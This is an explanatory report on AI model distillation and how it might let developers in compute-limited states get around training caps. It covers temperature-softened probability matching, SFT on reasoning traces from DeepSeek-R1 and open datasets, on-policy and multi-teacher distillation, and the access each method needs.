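# Distilling Frontier AI Models into Open-Weight Models as a Way Around Limits on Training

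## What distillation is and why it matters under a limit on training

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Engineers devised the method to shrink their own large models into versions that were cheaper to run, and they still use it for that. It also lets a developer give its model some of the skill of a model that another company built at far greater expense, which has made it a policy concern. One way for governments to limit how capable AI becomes, or who has the most capable AI, is to limit the computing power used in training. Distillation may let a developer gain some of that capability without the computing power.

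### How a language model acquires its abilities

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters.

Pre-training is the first and largest phase. The developer runs trillions of tokens of general text through the network, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this phase uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has learned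 grammar, facts and a good deal of skill, but it only continues the text it is given, so it makes a poor assistant.

Post-training makes the base model useful, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses token by token. SFT uses the same arithmetic as pre-training, but with far less data, chosen more carefully. The responses can come from human experts, which is slow and expensive, or from another model.

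In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. For mathematics and programming, software can check the result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. The model writes several answers to one problem, a checker marks each right or wrong, and the algorithm shifts the model towards the answers that did better than the others. RL can find solutions that no example contained, but doing so takes a great many attempts.

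Researchers have not settled whether post-training adds ability or mostly brings out what the model learned in pre-training. The answer matters a lot for a limit on training, because distillation from another company's model usually happens in post-training.

Whether a model can serve as a teacher depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it, train it further and read its output probabilities. Other developers keep the model on their own computers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes customers' requests and returns text. Open weights can matter for the student as well as the teacher, since the student is often trained from an existing open-weight base model.

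### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which addressed a deployment problem. Averaging the predictions of many networks was more accurate than using one, but running all of them for a large number of users took too much computation. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that a single small model could acquire what such an ensemble had learned.

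Hinton and colleagues trained the small model on the probabilities the large one computed, including those of wrong answers. An image classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Those ratios contain information about how the classifier generalises that an ordinary label such as "car" lacks.

The difficulty is that the informative probabilities are often so close to zero that they barely affect training. The remedy is a temperature, $T$. A network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each option $i$, and turns the scores into probabilities like this:

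$$q_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the network's normal output, and a higher $T$ makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the logits for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and less than 0.01%. At $T = 5$ they are about 70%, 21% and 9%, so the two wrong answers together get about 30%.

Write $p_i(T)$ for the teacher's softened probabilities, $q_i(T)$ for the student's, and $y$ for the correct answer. The student's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then a weighted sum:

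$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\bigl[-\log q_y(1)\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\,T^2\Bigl[-\sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T)\Bigr]$$

The left-hand term is ordinary training on the correct answer. The right-hand term is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with most of the weight, $\lambda$, on the teacher term. Softening multiplies that term's effect on the parameters by about $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ cancels this.

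On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large "teacher" network made 67 test errors, and a smaller "student" network made 146 with ordinary training. The student made only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's softened outputs. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the small probability of "3" that the teacher gave to pictures of other digits.

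For a language model, the options are tokens, and the loss is a sum over every position in the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gemma and Gemini and Apple's models among the families that gained from pre-training students this way.

### Training on the teacher's text

Matching probabilities requires access to them, and API customers generally get only text. Most people therefore now use "distillation" to mean a simpler method, in which a developer sends the teacher many prompts and runs SFT on the responses. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" describes this better, since the 2015 method does not work through an API at all.

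Mathematically the gap is smaller than it sounds. When only text is available, the teacher's distribution at each position shrinks to the one token it happened to write, $y_t$, and the loss, as van Duijn and colleagues show, becomes the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and everything the teacher wrote before position $t$. Over enough samples, this amounts to matching the teacher's unsoftened probabilities. But each sample gives the student one token, while the strict method gives it the whole distribution, so the student needs more text to learn as much. Hinton and colleagues noted that a student trained on soft targets can often learn from much less data.

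But the text method works with any model that answers questions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. The developer can also discard bad answers before training.

### The imitation models of 2023

In early 2023 several groups tried distilling OpenAI's models. They built on a technique called Self-Instruct, in which researchers write a small set of example instructions and prompt a strong model to generate many more, with answers. Stanford trained Alpaca this way from Meta's open LLaMA model, and the developers of Vicuna, a similar model, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage.

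Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, drawn from about 50,000 shared dialogues and some smaller collections. Crowd workers who compared answers without knowing their origin rated about 70% of the student models' outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and exam-style questions, the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse, and training them on more imitation data did not help.

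The discrepancy came from style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did too 13% of the time before imitation training, compared with 81% for the student trained on the most imitation data. Nearly all the student's answers had an authoritative tone, whether or not they were right, and raters without expertise or much time could miss the errors. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

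Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pre-training, and that fine-tuning trains it to draw on what it already has. The imitation data was roughly a thousandth the size of the pre-training data. On this view, if a student model lacks a fact that its teacher has, training it to answer like the teacher trains it to guess.

The paper's results are more encouraging than its title, though. Imitation worked on a narrow task. When the same 13-billion-parameter model trained on some 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 27, most of the way to the teacher's. Larger base models also did steadily better, and the paper acknowledges that a group whose base model was already as good as its rival's could easily copy the rival's persona and behaviour. The experiments covered only plain SFT on small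 students, using chat data that was readily available.

Training on different data could still give a different result. In 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. A student model trained on these traces gets the method as well as the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made strong small students from the traces of its own R1 model. It was again an open question whether a student gains ability or only copies the teacher's style.

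### What a training-run cap limits

A training-run cap limits the total computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations. The case for a cap is that much of the gain in AI capability over the past decade came from larger training runs.

A capped state is one whose developers cannot train models on the scale of frontier models, the most capable at a given date. The obstacle may be an agreement or a lack of chips. China is the current example of a chip shortage. According to CNAS, American export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them have left it with a large and growing deficit in computing power. An agreement limits only the computing that its text counts as training, but a shortage limits all the computing a developer does.

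Distillation might weaken either sort of limit because the teacher's computation took place elsewhere. If an uncapped developer trains a model with an enormous amount of computation, the model may find good ways of fixing faulty software through RL and many failed attempts. The student's developer receives the finished solutions as text and does not have to repeat the search. Fine-tuning on those solutions takes little computation compared with the teacher's training run. The provider's machines also generate the text, which, CNAS argues, frees the student's developer to use its own chips for other work. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and thinks getting access to a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

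Some experimental evidence suggests that a ready-made teacher is valuable. Busbridge and colleagues, working with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, found that distillation used computation more efficiently than ordinary pre-training, up to a threshold that rose with the size of the student. This held only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, so a developer that had to train a teacher for just one student did better with ordinary pre-training. Someone who can query another company's model already has a teacher, without paying to train it. But these experiments used the teacher's full probabilities, so they are only suggestive about distillation from text alone.

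There are also reasons to expect distillation to get around a cap only partly. The student needs a decent base model, and a cap restricts the pre-training that produces one. RL, which now matters a great deal for the best models, requires the student to generate its own attempts, which Lambert points out takes most of the computation in RL. Somebody also has to build the teacher. Bengio and colleagues conclude that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, though it can speed the spread of capabilities, even from closed models. Still, a student probably doesn't always have to trail its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

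Developers routinely and lawfully distil their own models. Anthropic called the method widely used and legitimate in the same announcement that accused three Chinese companies of abusing it. Black Forest Labs used it to make smaller, open-weight versions of its premium image generator, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers make custom versions of its models. Providers object to unauthorised distillation, which breaks their terms or access rules. Most commercial terms of service forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs. CNAS calls unauthorised extraction "adversarial distillation" when it is done on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under that adversary's jurisdiction.

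A government that wanted to stop developers from using distillation to get around a training limit could therefore hardly ban the technique, and would have to restrict access to the strongest models. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on how much of a teacher's capability a student gains, and its success depends on how well providers can keep developers in a capped state from getting the models' answers, directly or through someone else.

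## Training on reasoning traces: the DeepSeek-R1 recipe

The best-documented case of distillation from a reasoning model is DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, and DeepSeek released it with six smaller models trained on reasoning traces from the same project. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the data and training in enough detail to follow the whole process.

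DeepSeek owned the teacher, and the students began as open-weight models from Alibaba (the Qwen family) and Meta (Llama). Outsiders were free to repeat the exercise. DeepSeek (2025) put R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and changed its terms so that API customers could use the outputs for fine-tuning and distillation. So nobody had to break an access rule to distil from R1, or even needed an account with DeepSeek. (Allegations that R1's own training data came partly from American models are a separate matter.)

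### Making the examples

The teacher got its skill from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and rewarded it for correct final answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. During training, the score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest for secondary-school students. But its reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

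DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model. It collected several thousand prompts with correct R1-Zero traces and used human annotators and its chat model V3 to put the traces into a readable style. It then fine-tuned the base model on them and ran RL again. The checkpoint at the end of that run, an unfinished version of R1, generated the reasoning examples later used to train the student models.

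DeepSeek produced those examples by rejection sampling, which means generating several attempts at each problem and keeping only the good ones. A program checked the final answer where possible. For some other problems, DeepSeek used V3 to judge the attempt against a reference answer. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, and about 600,000 examples remained after all this filtering.

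Roughly 200,000 more samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. Many came from the data DeepSeek had used to post-train V3. For some tasks, V3 wrote out its reasoning before the answer, but a prompt like "hello" got a reply with no reasoning.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
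| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

That comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, only 6% of them from the general tasks. The total is nearly thirty times the size of the largest imitation dataset Gudibande and colleagues tried in 2023, but only about 0.03% of the size of V3's pre-training text.

### From a prompt to a training target

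One of the examples DeepSeek published is a contest problem. Let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are positive numbers that add up to 17. For exactly one $n$, $S_n$ is a whole number, and the task is to find that $n$.

The trace starts with a geometric idea, treating each square root as the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle. It then switches to calculus and arrives at $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$. The next lines read "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps", and the model goes back over the derivation before continuing. Calling the whole number $m$ gives $m^2-n^4=289$, or

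$$(m-n^2)(m+n^2)=289$$

Since 289 is 17 squared, the two factors must be either 1 and 289 or 17 and 17. A pair of 17s would make $n$ zero, so the factors are 1 and 289. This gives $m=145$ and $n^2=144$, so the answer is $n=12$. The model checks this by substituting 12 into the formula, then writes out the solution without the false starts.

For a problem like this, the filter checks only the final answer. A program finds 12 in the response, compares it with the reference answer and keeps the example. DeepSeek would have discarded an attempt that ended in 17, even if most of the working was good, and would have kept one that ended in 12 despite a mistake in the middle.

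The student then trains with the question as the prompt and the teacher's trace and solution as the target, including the hesitation and the checking. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss, $-\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, summed over the target tokens. A token the student gave 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one it gave 1% adds about 4.6. Training therefore corrects the student most where the teacher did something the student was unlikely to do, such as stopping to check a result.

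The average mathematics example in DeepSeek's data supplies about 6,000 tokens of this signal, while training on only the answer "12" would supply one or two.

### The six students

DeepSeek fine-tuned six models on the 800,000 examples, going through the data two or three times, and did no RL afterwards. Three were plain base models: Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two smallest were Qwen2.5-Math models, which had extra mathematical training. The largest was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained as an assistant.

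The table adds two comparisons from the same paper. DeepSeek also fine-tuned its own V3-Base on these examples, then applied a final round of RL to produce R1.

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | Maths-tuned | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen student, 7B | Maths-tuned | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
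| Llama student, 8B | Base | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen student, 14B | Base | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 32B | Base | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama student, 70B | Instruction-tuned | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| V3-Base after SFT, 671B | Base | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 1746 |
| R1, 671B | V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | – | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

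All scores except the Codeforces rating are the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt. MATH-500 tests mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests doctoral-level science, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces use problems from programming contests.

The 1.5-billion-parameter student easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics, which got a lot of attention. But it scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets about 25%, and solved only half as many LiveCodeBench problems.

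The V3-Base row is probably the most useful for a developer under a training cap, because it shows how much a far larger base model gained from the same training examples. The 32-billion-parameter student scored within 6 points of the larger model on AIME 2024, a gap of less than two problems out of 30, and 9 points behind it on GPQA Diamond. A mid-sized base model seems able to learn most of the contest mathematics but less of the science.

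DeepSeek did not list the starting models' scores without the traces. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, later compared the 32B student with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had post-trained conventionally from the same base. The student scored 70.3 on AIME 2024 against 15.7 for Alibaba's model, and 61.8 against 44.6 on GPQA. It scored slightly lower on PopQA, which asks about obscure facts (26.7 against 28.0), and much lower on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat (26.2 against 81.9).

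This partly supports Gudibande and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning mostly draws on what a model already knows. The traces don't seem to have taught the student new facts. But the mathematics scores are much too high to be explained by style, since a confident tone does not produce correct answers to contest problems. The student had learned a way of working through problems that made far better use of its base model's knowledge.

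### Distillation against RL on the same base

A developer could in principle skip the teacher and train the student directly with RL. DeepSeek tried this on Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its best Qwen student, using math, coding and science problems. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

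The RL-only model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 for the distilled one. It also trailed on LiveCodeBench (40.2 to 57.2), GPQA Diamond (55.0 to 62.1) and MATH-500 (91.6 to 94.3). RL had only brought the base model roughly level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own early reasoning model of that size.

Guo and colleagues concluded that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, whereas large-scale RL on the small model needs enormous computing power and may still do worse than distillation. They also thought going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" might still require stronger base models and more RL.

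The comparison is about as direct as possible for the student, but it leaves out the resources used to make the teacher. It also compares distillation with RL that starts directly from a base model, which is a hard way to do RL because a small model that rarely solves a problem produces few correct answers to reward. In early experiments, DeepSeek got no meaningful gain on AIME from running RL on a 7-billion-parameter model. A later run on a different 7B model, Qwen2-Math, did reach 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

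DeepSeek expected that running RL on its distilled models would improve them substantially, but left that experiment to others. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested two models that other groups had made by running RL on DeepSeek's 7B student. Across twelve benchmarks, the student averaged 42.9 and the two RL-trained versions averaged 51.6 and 52.9. So RL can substantially improve a small model that has already been distilled.

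### What the open recipes found

DeepSeek published the students' weights but not their training data, so researchers who wanted to understand the recipe had to rebuild the data. OpenThoughts, a collaboration among universities and companies, did this most systematically. Its 7B models scored 12.7% on AIME 2025 when trained on 17,000 examples, 25.3% with 114,000 and 38.7% with about a million. The third version of the dataset was only slightly larger, at 1.2 million examples, but raised the score to 53.3%, largely because of better choices about the data.

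To make those choices, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In a typical experiment, they changed one step of the process, generated 31,600 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The choice of questions mattered a lot. Drawing code questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, against 36.4 for a mix of sixteen sources. Selecting questions that another model rated as difficult or answered at length also helped. So did reusing good questions, and the final dataset has up to 16 different answers to the same question.

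Checking the answers made surprisingly little difference. The researchers generated 63,200 mathematics answers and compared several ways of picking half of them. Training on a random half led to an average score of 41.6, and training on a half chosen with GPT verification led to 40.0. This suggests that DeepSeek may not have needed to put so much effort into throwing out wrong answers. Perhaps a failed attempt at a hard problem still contains many valid steps. Developers can apparently do without an answer key, at least for SFT.

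The final OpenThinker3-7B, trained without any RL, averaged 55.3 on the twelve benchmarks, 12.4 points above DeepSeek's 7B student. Some of that lead looks fragile. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2 on GPQA Diamond and their own model at 53.7. When Ettinger and colleagues tested the same two models on GPQA, DeepSeek's scored 54.4 and OpenThinker3 scored 47.6. OpenThinker3 led in mathematics in both sets of tests. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, it scored 10.2, slightly below the 12.7 of the model it started from.

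The Allen Institute built on this dataset for Olmo 3, which has 7B and 32B reasoning models. It used about 2.25 million SFT examples, a third of them mathematics examples from OpenThoughts 3. Most of the traces came from R1 and QwQ-32B, the finished version of Alibaba's reasoning model. To choose the mix, the team added one kind of data at a time to a base set of 100,000 examples. Nearly every addition improved some scores, but many also lowered others. Examples with strict formatting instructions, for instance, raised an instruction-following score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0.

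After Olmo 3's main round of SFT, further SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B, a newer and stronger model, made the student worse. Ettinger and colleagues took this as a sign that the student had little left to gain from imitation. The same traces helped when the team paired each with a much worse one from a tiny model and trained the student to prefer the better one. For the 7B model, this raised the AIME 2025 score from 57.6 to 62.7, and RL then raised it to 64.6.

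### Where small open models stand now

Newer models have surpassed the ones DeepSeek distilled from R1 in January 2025. In the Olmo 3 team's tests on AIME 2025, DeepSeek's 32B student scored 56.3, while Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a quarter of the size, scored 67.8. The 32B Olmo 3.1 Think reached 78.1 by the end of the year. R1 had scored 75% on one of that year's two AIME exams.

Researchers have since moved on to agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by issuing commands and reading the results. An agent's trace records these steps, so the student learns when to run a test or open a file as well as how to reason. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 such traces, which raised its average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8 to 44.8. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, rose from 29.1% to 54.0%.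 The full R1 had scored 49.2%, though with different tools. The fine-tuned model solved only 26.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set of command-line tasks.

When the researchers generated more traces from the same tasks, the gains levelled off at around 32,000 examples. After they rewrote some of the tasks to add variety, scores kept rising up to the full 100,000 examples. Dropping any trace with fewer than five exchanges between the model and the computer also helped.

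Their experiments on an 8B model show how much RL can depend on earlier distillation. RL applied directly to Qwen3-8B raised its average on three benchmarks from 2.7 to 3.6. After SFT on a modest number of a teacher's traces, RL raised the average from 15.1 to 21.7. The 8B model trained on 10,000 traces, followed by RL on another 5,000 tasks, did slightly better over all seven benchmarks than one trained on 100,000 traces alone.

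### Choosing a teacher

In these experiments, the best model often wasn't the best teacher. Guha and colleagues compared R1 with QwQ-32B, which has about a twentieth of R1's parameters. R1 was stronger on average, with a 23-point lead on one set of science and mathematics questions. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics traces averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for those trained on R1's. For code traces, the averages were 44.2 and 42.3.

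The agent experiments gave a more striking result. Raoof and colleagues had five teachers attempt the same mix of tasks and trained an 8B student on 10,000 traces from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five at such tasks, and its student was the weakest:

| Teacher | Student's average on three agent benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.6 |
| GLM-5 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 18.2 |
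| GLM-4.6 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.9 |

The four better teachers are all Chinese open-weight models. GLM-4.7 ranked first by a narrow margin when the researchers weighted each benchmark equally, and they used it for the final dataset.

Nobody has a full explanation. Part of the problem with GPT-5.3-Codex may be that OpenAI withholds its models' raw reasoning, so a student model is trained on the actions without the reasoning behind them. That can't explain the case of R1, whose traces are complete.

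Another possibility is that strong models skip steps that a weaker student needs. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) tested this with two 8B teachers of nearly identical accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%, one of which had extra training to keep its reasoning short. The student reached 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the terse one. That student didn't copy traces, and instead the teacher's preferences among tokens guided its RL, but a student copying terse traces could well have the same trouble.

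The fit between teacher and student seems to matter in general. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers of 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B. R1 was a poor match for a 3B student, but so was a 4B teacher for a 14B student. Teachers from an unfamiliar model family also tended to do badly. The study found no simple rule based on size or family for predicting which pairs would work.

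Similar results appear in pre-training, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that even a teacher weaker than its student can help at this stage. Mistral got better small models by pre-training them with its mid-sized Mistral Small as the teacher than with the much stronger Mistral Medium. But according to *Ministral 3* (2026), the same family of students did benefit from a more capable Medium model as the teacher in post-training.

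Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes on his Substack that the leading open projects have had a very hard time switching to the strongest models as teachers. He suspects that open-weight models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. If so, closing off the best American APIs would hinder a state under a training cap less than it appears to, since the state might be able to download a good teacher for free.

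Relying heavily on these comparisons would be risky, though, because most of the students had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and some were probably too weak to follow a frontier model's reasoning. A capped state with a large base model of its own would have a much more capable student, and could need a stronger teacher to improve it.

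## Other uses of a stronger model in training, and the access each needs

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's traces sees only text the teacher wrote, so it is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. Once it makes an error the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from text unlike what it trained on, and more errors tend to follow. The problem grows with the length of the answer. Some newer methods address this by having the stronger model respond to what the student writes. Others use the stronger model for work around the training run, such as setting problems or sorting data. Most of these methods need only the stronger model's text, but a few need much more access to the model.

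### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer, and the developer runs it through the teacher to get the probability the teacher assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The teacher doesn't generate any text. Training then raises the student's probability for tokens the teacher rated more likely than the student did, and lowers it for tokens the teacher rated less likely.

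Write $q$ for the student's probabilities and $p$ for the teacher's, as before. The loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Bigl[\sum_t \sum_v q(v\mid y_{<t})\,\log\frac{q(v\mid y_{<t})}{p(v\mid y_{<t})}\Bigr]$$

The answer $y$ now comes from the student, and $v$ runs over every token that could come next. Suppose that at some step in a calculation there are only three options:

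| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | $\log(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| "multiply" | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 |
| "subtract" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The divergence at this step is $0.6 \times 1.79 - 0.3 \times 0.98 = 0.78$. Many developers skip the sum and use the last column's value for the token the student wrote as the reward. If the student wrote "add", the reward is −1.79 and "add" becomes less likely. The reward averages −0.78 over many samples, so it estimates the divergence with the sign reversed.

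Ordinary RL gives one reward for a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long. *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up by the American AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example of a finer signal, in which a teacher model scores each token of a student's answer. A small student model was asked how many ice cubes were in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

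On-policy distillation can take much less computation than RL. Thinking Machines Lab cites an experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team on a student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after SFT. RL raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The start-up's own replication took a student from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. By extrapolating the SFT results to two million prompts, the start-up estimated that SFT would need 9 to 30 times as much computation for the same gain, depending on whether one counts the computation used to generate the SFT data.

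The method depends on the student already being fairly good. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that penalising a bad token does not tell the student which token to write instead. If the student almost never writes the right one, it gets little help, so developers usually run SFT first. The teacher can also be a poor guide to text it would never have written. The survey reports that in mathematics, a teacher's accuracy in continuing a student's work falls as the student's part gets longer. The two models also normally have to share a tokenizer, the fixed scheme for cutting text into tokens. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that this is part of why the method thrives inside a single company's model family.

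The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, so access to probabilities for the teacher's own answers is not enough. The simplest version needs one number per token. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes a common compromise, which compares the models on only the student's 16 most probable tokens. For its V4 model, DeepSeek used the full distribution over the vocabulary. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek did this because estimates from single tokens are noisy and can make training unstable. To make using the full distribution practical, DeepSeek loaded the teachers' weights on demand and stored their internal activations, which required access to the models themselves.

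A developer can also get token-level scores without an outside teacher's probabilities by using self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has seen a hint. Lambert describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trained Composer 2.5 from the open-weight Kimi K2.5. A judge looked for common errors in the model's attempts and inserted a hint where it found an error. Training then moved the model towards what it would have written with the hint. Because the hint is only text, a closed frontier model could in principle write it.

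### Several teachers at once

RL on one kind of task often interferes with skills in another, and companies have started to use distillation to avoid this. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Xiaomi used for its 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash. The developer fine-tunes a base model, makes several copies, and runs RL separately on each to produce specialists in fields such as mathematics and software engineering. The original fine-tuned model then becomes the student and attempts problems from every field, and the specialist for each field scores its tokens.

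A 30-billion-parameter student recovered 94% of the specialists' gains over the starting point, averaged over three fields. RL on all the fields together recovered 88%, and SFT on the specialists' answers recovered 82%. MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks.

In the experiment that matters most for a capped state, Ma and colleagues tried and failed to improve the student by replacing its mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model from the same family as the student. The student scored 45.4% on AIME 2025 before distillation and 51.5% after learning from its own specialist, but only 45.6% after learning from the stronger teacher. On AIME 2026, the stronger teacher lowered the student's score. When the researchers used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens instead of single tokens, training collapsed and the student scored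 under 1%. The stronger teacher's probabilities were too different from the student's, with an initial divergence of 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the student's own specialist.

This result comes from one pair of models, and first training the student on the outside teacher's traces might have helped. But it suggests that multi-teacher distillation is mainly a way to combine skills a developer already has. A foreign frontier model could contribute earlier, through the SFT data. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks these extra stages make it harder to tell how much that data helps the final model.

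The method has spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models of 250 billion parameters each. The accelerators could not hold all twelve at once, so the developers kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded them one at a time.

The method works better for some skills than others. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student recovered nearly all of a finance specialist's ability but did poorly in medicine and tool use, where the specialists were trained with SFT rather than RL. Starting the student from a blend of the specialists' weights helped considerably. The method's advantage over simpler ones may also be small, since *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data did just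 as well.

### Grading the student's attempts

Many tasks that a developer might use for RL can't be checked automatically. For these tasks, the developer can send the student model's attempt to a stronger model and use its rating as the reward. CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language while preserving every interconnected feature, a result that only a highly capable model could judge.

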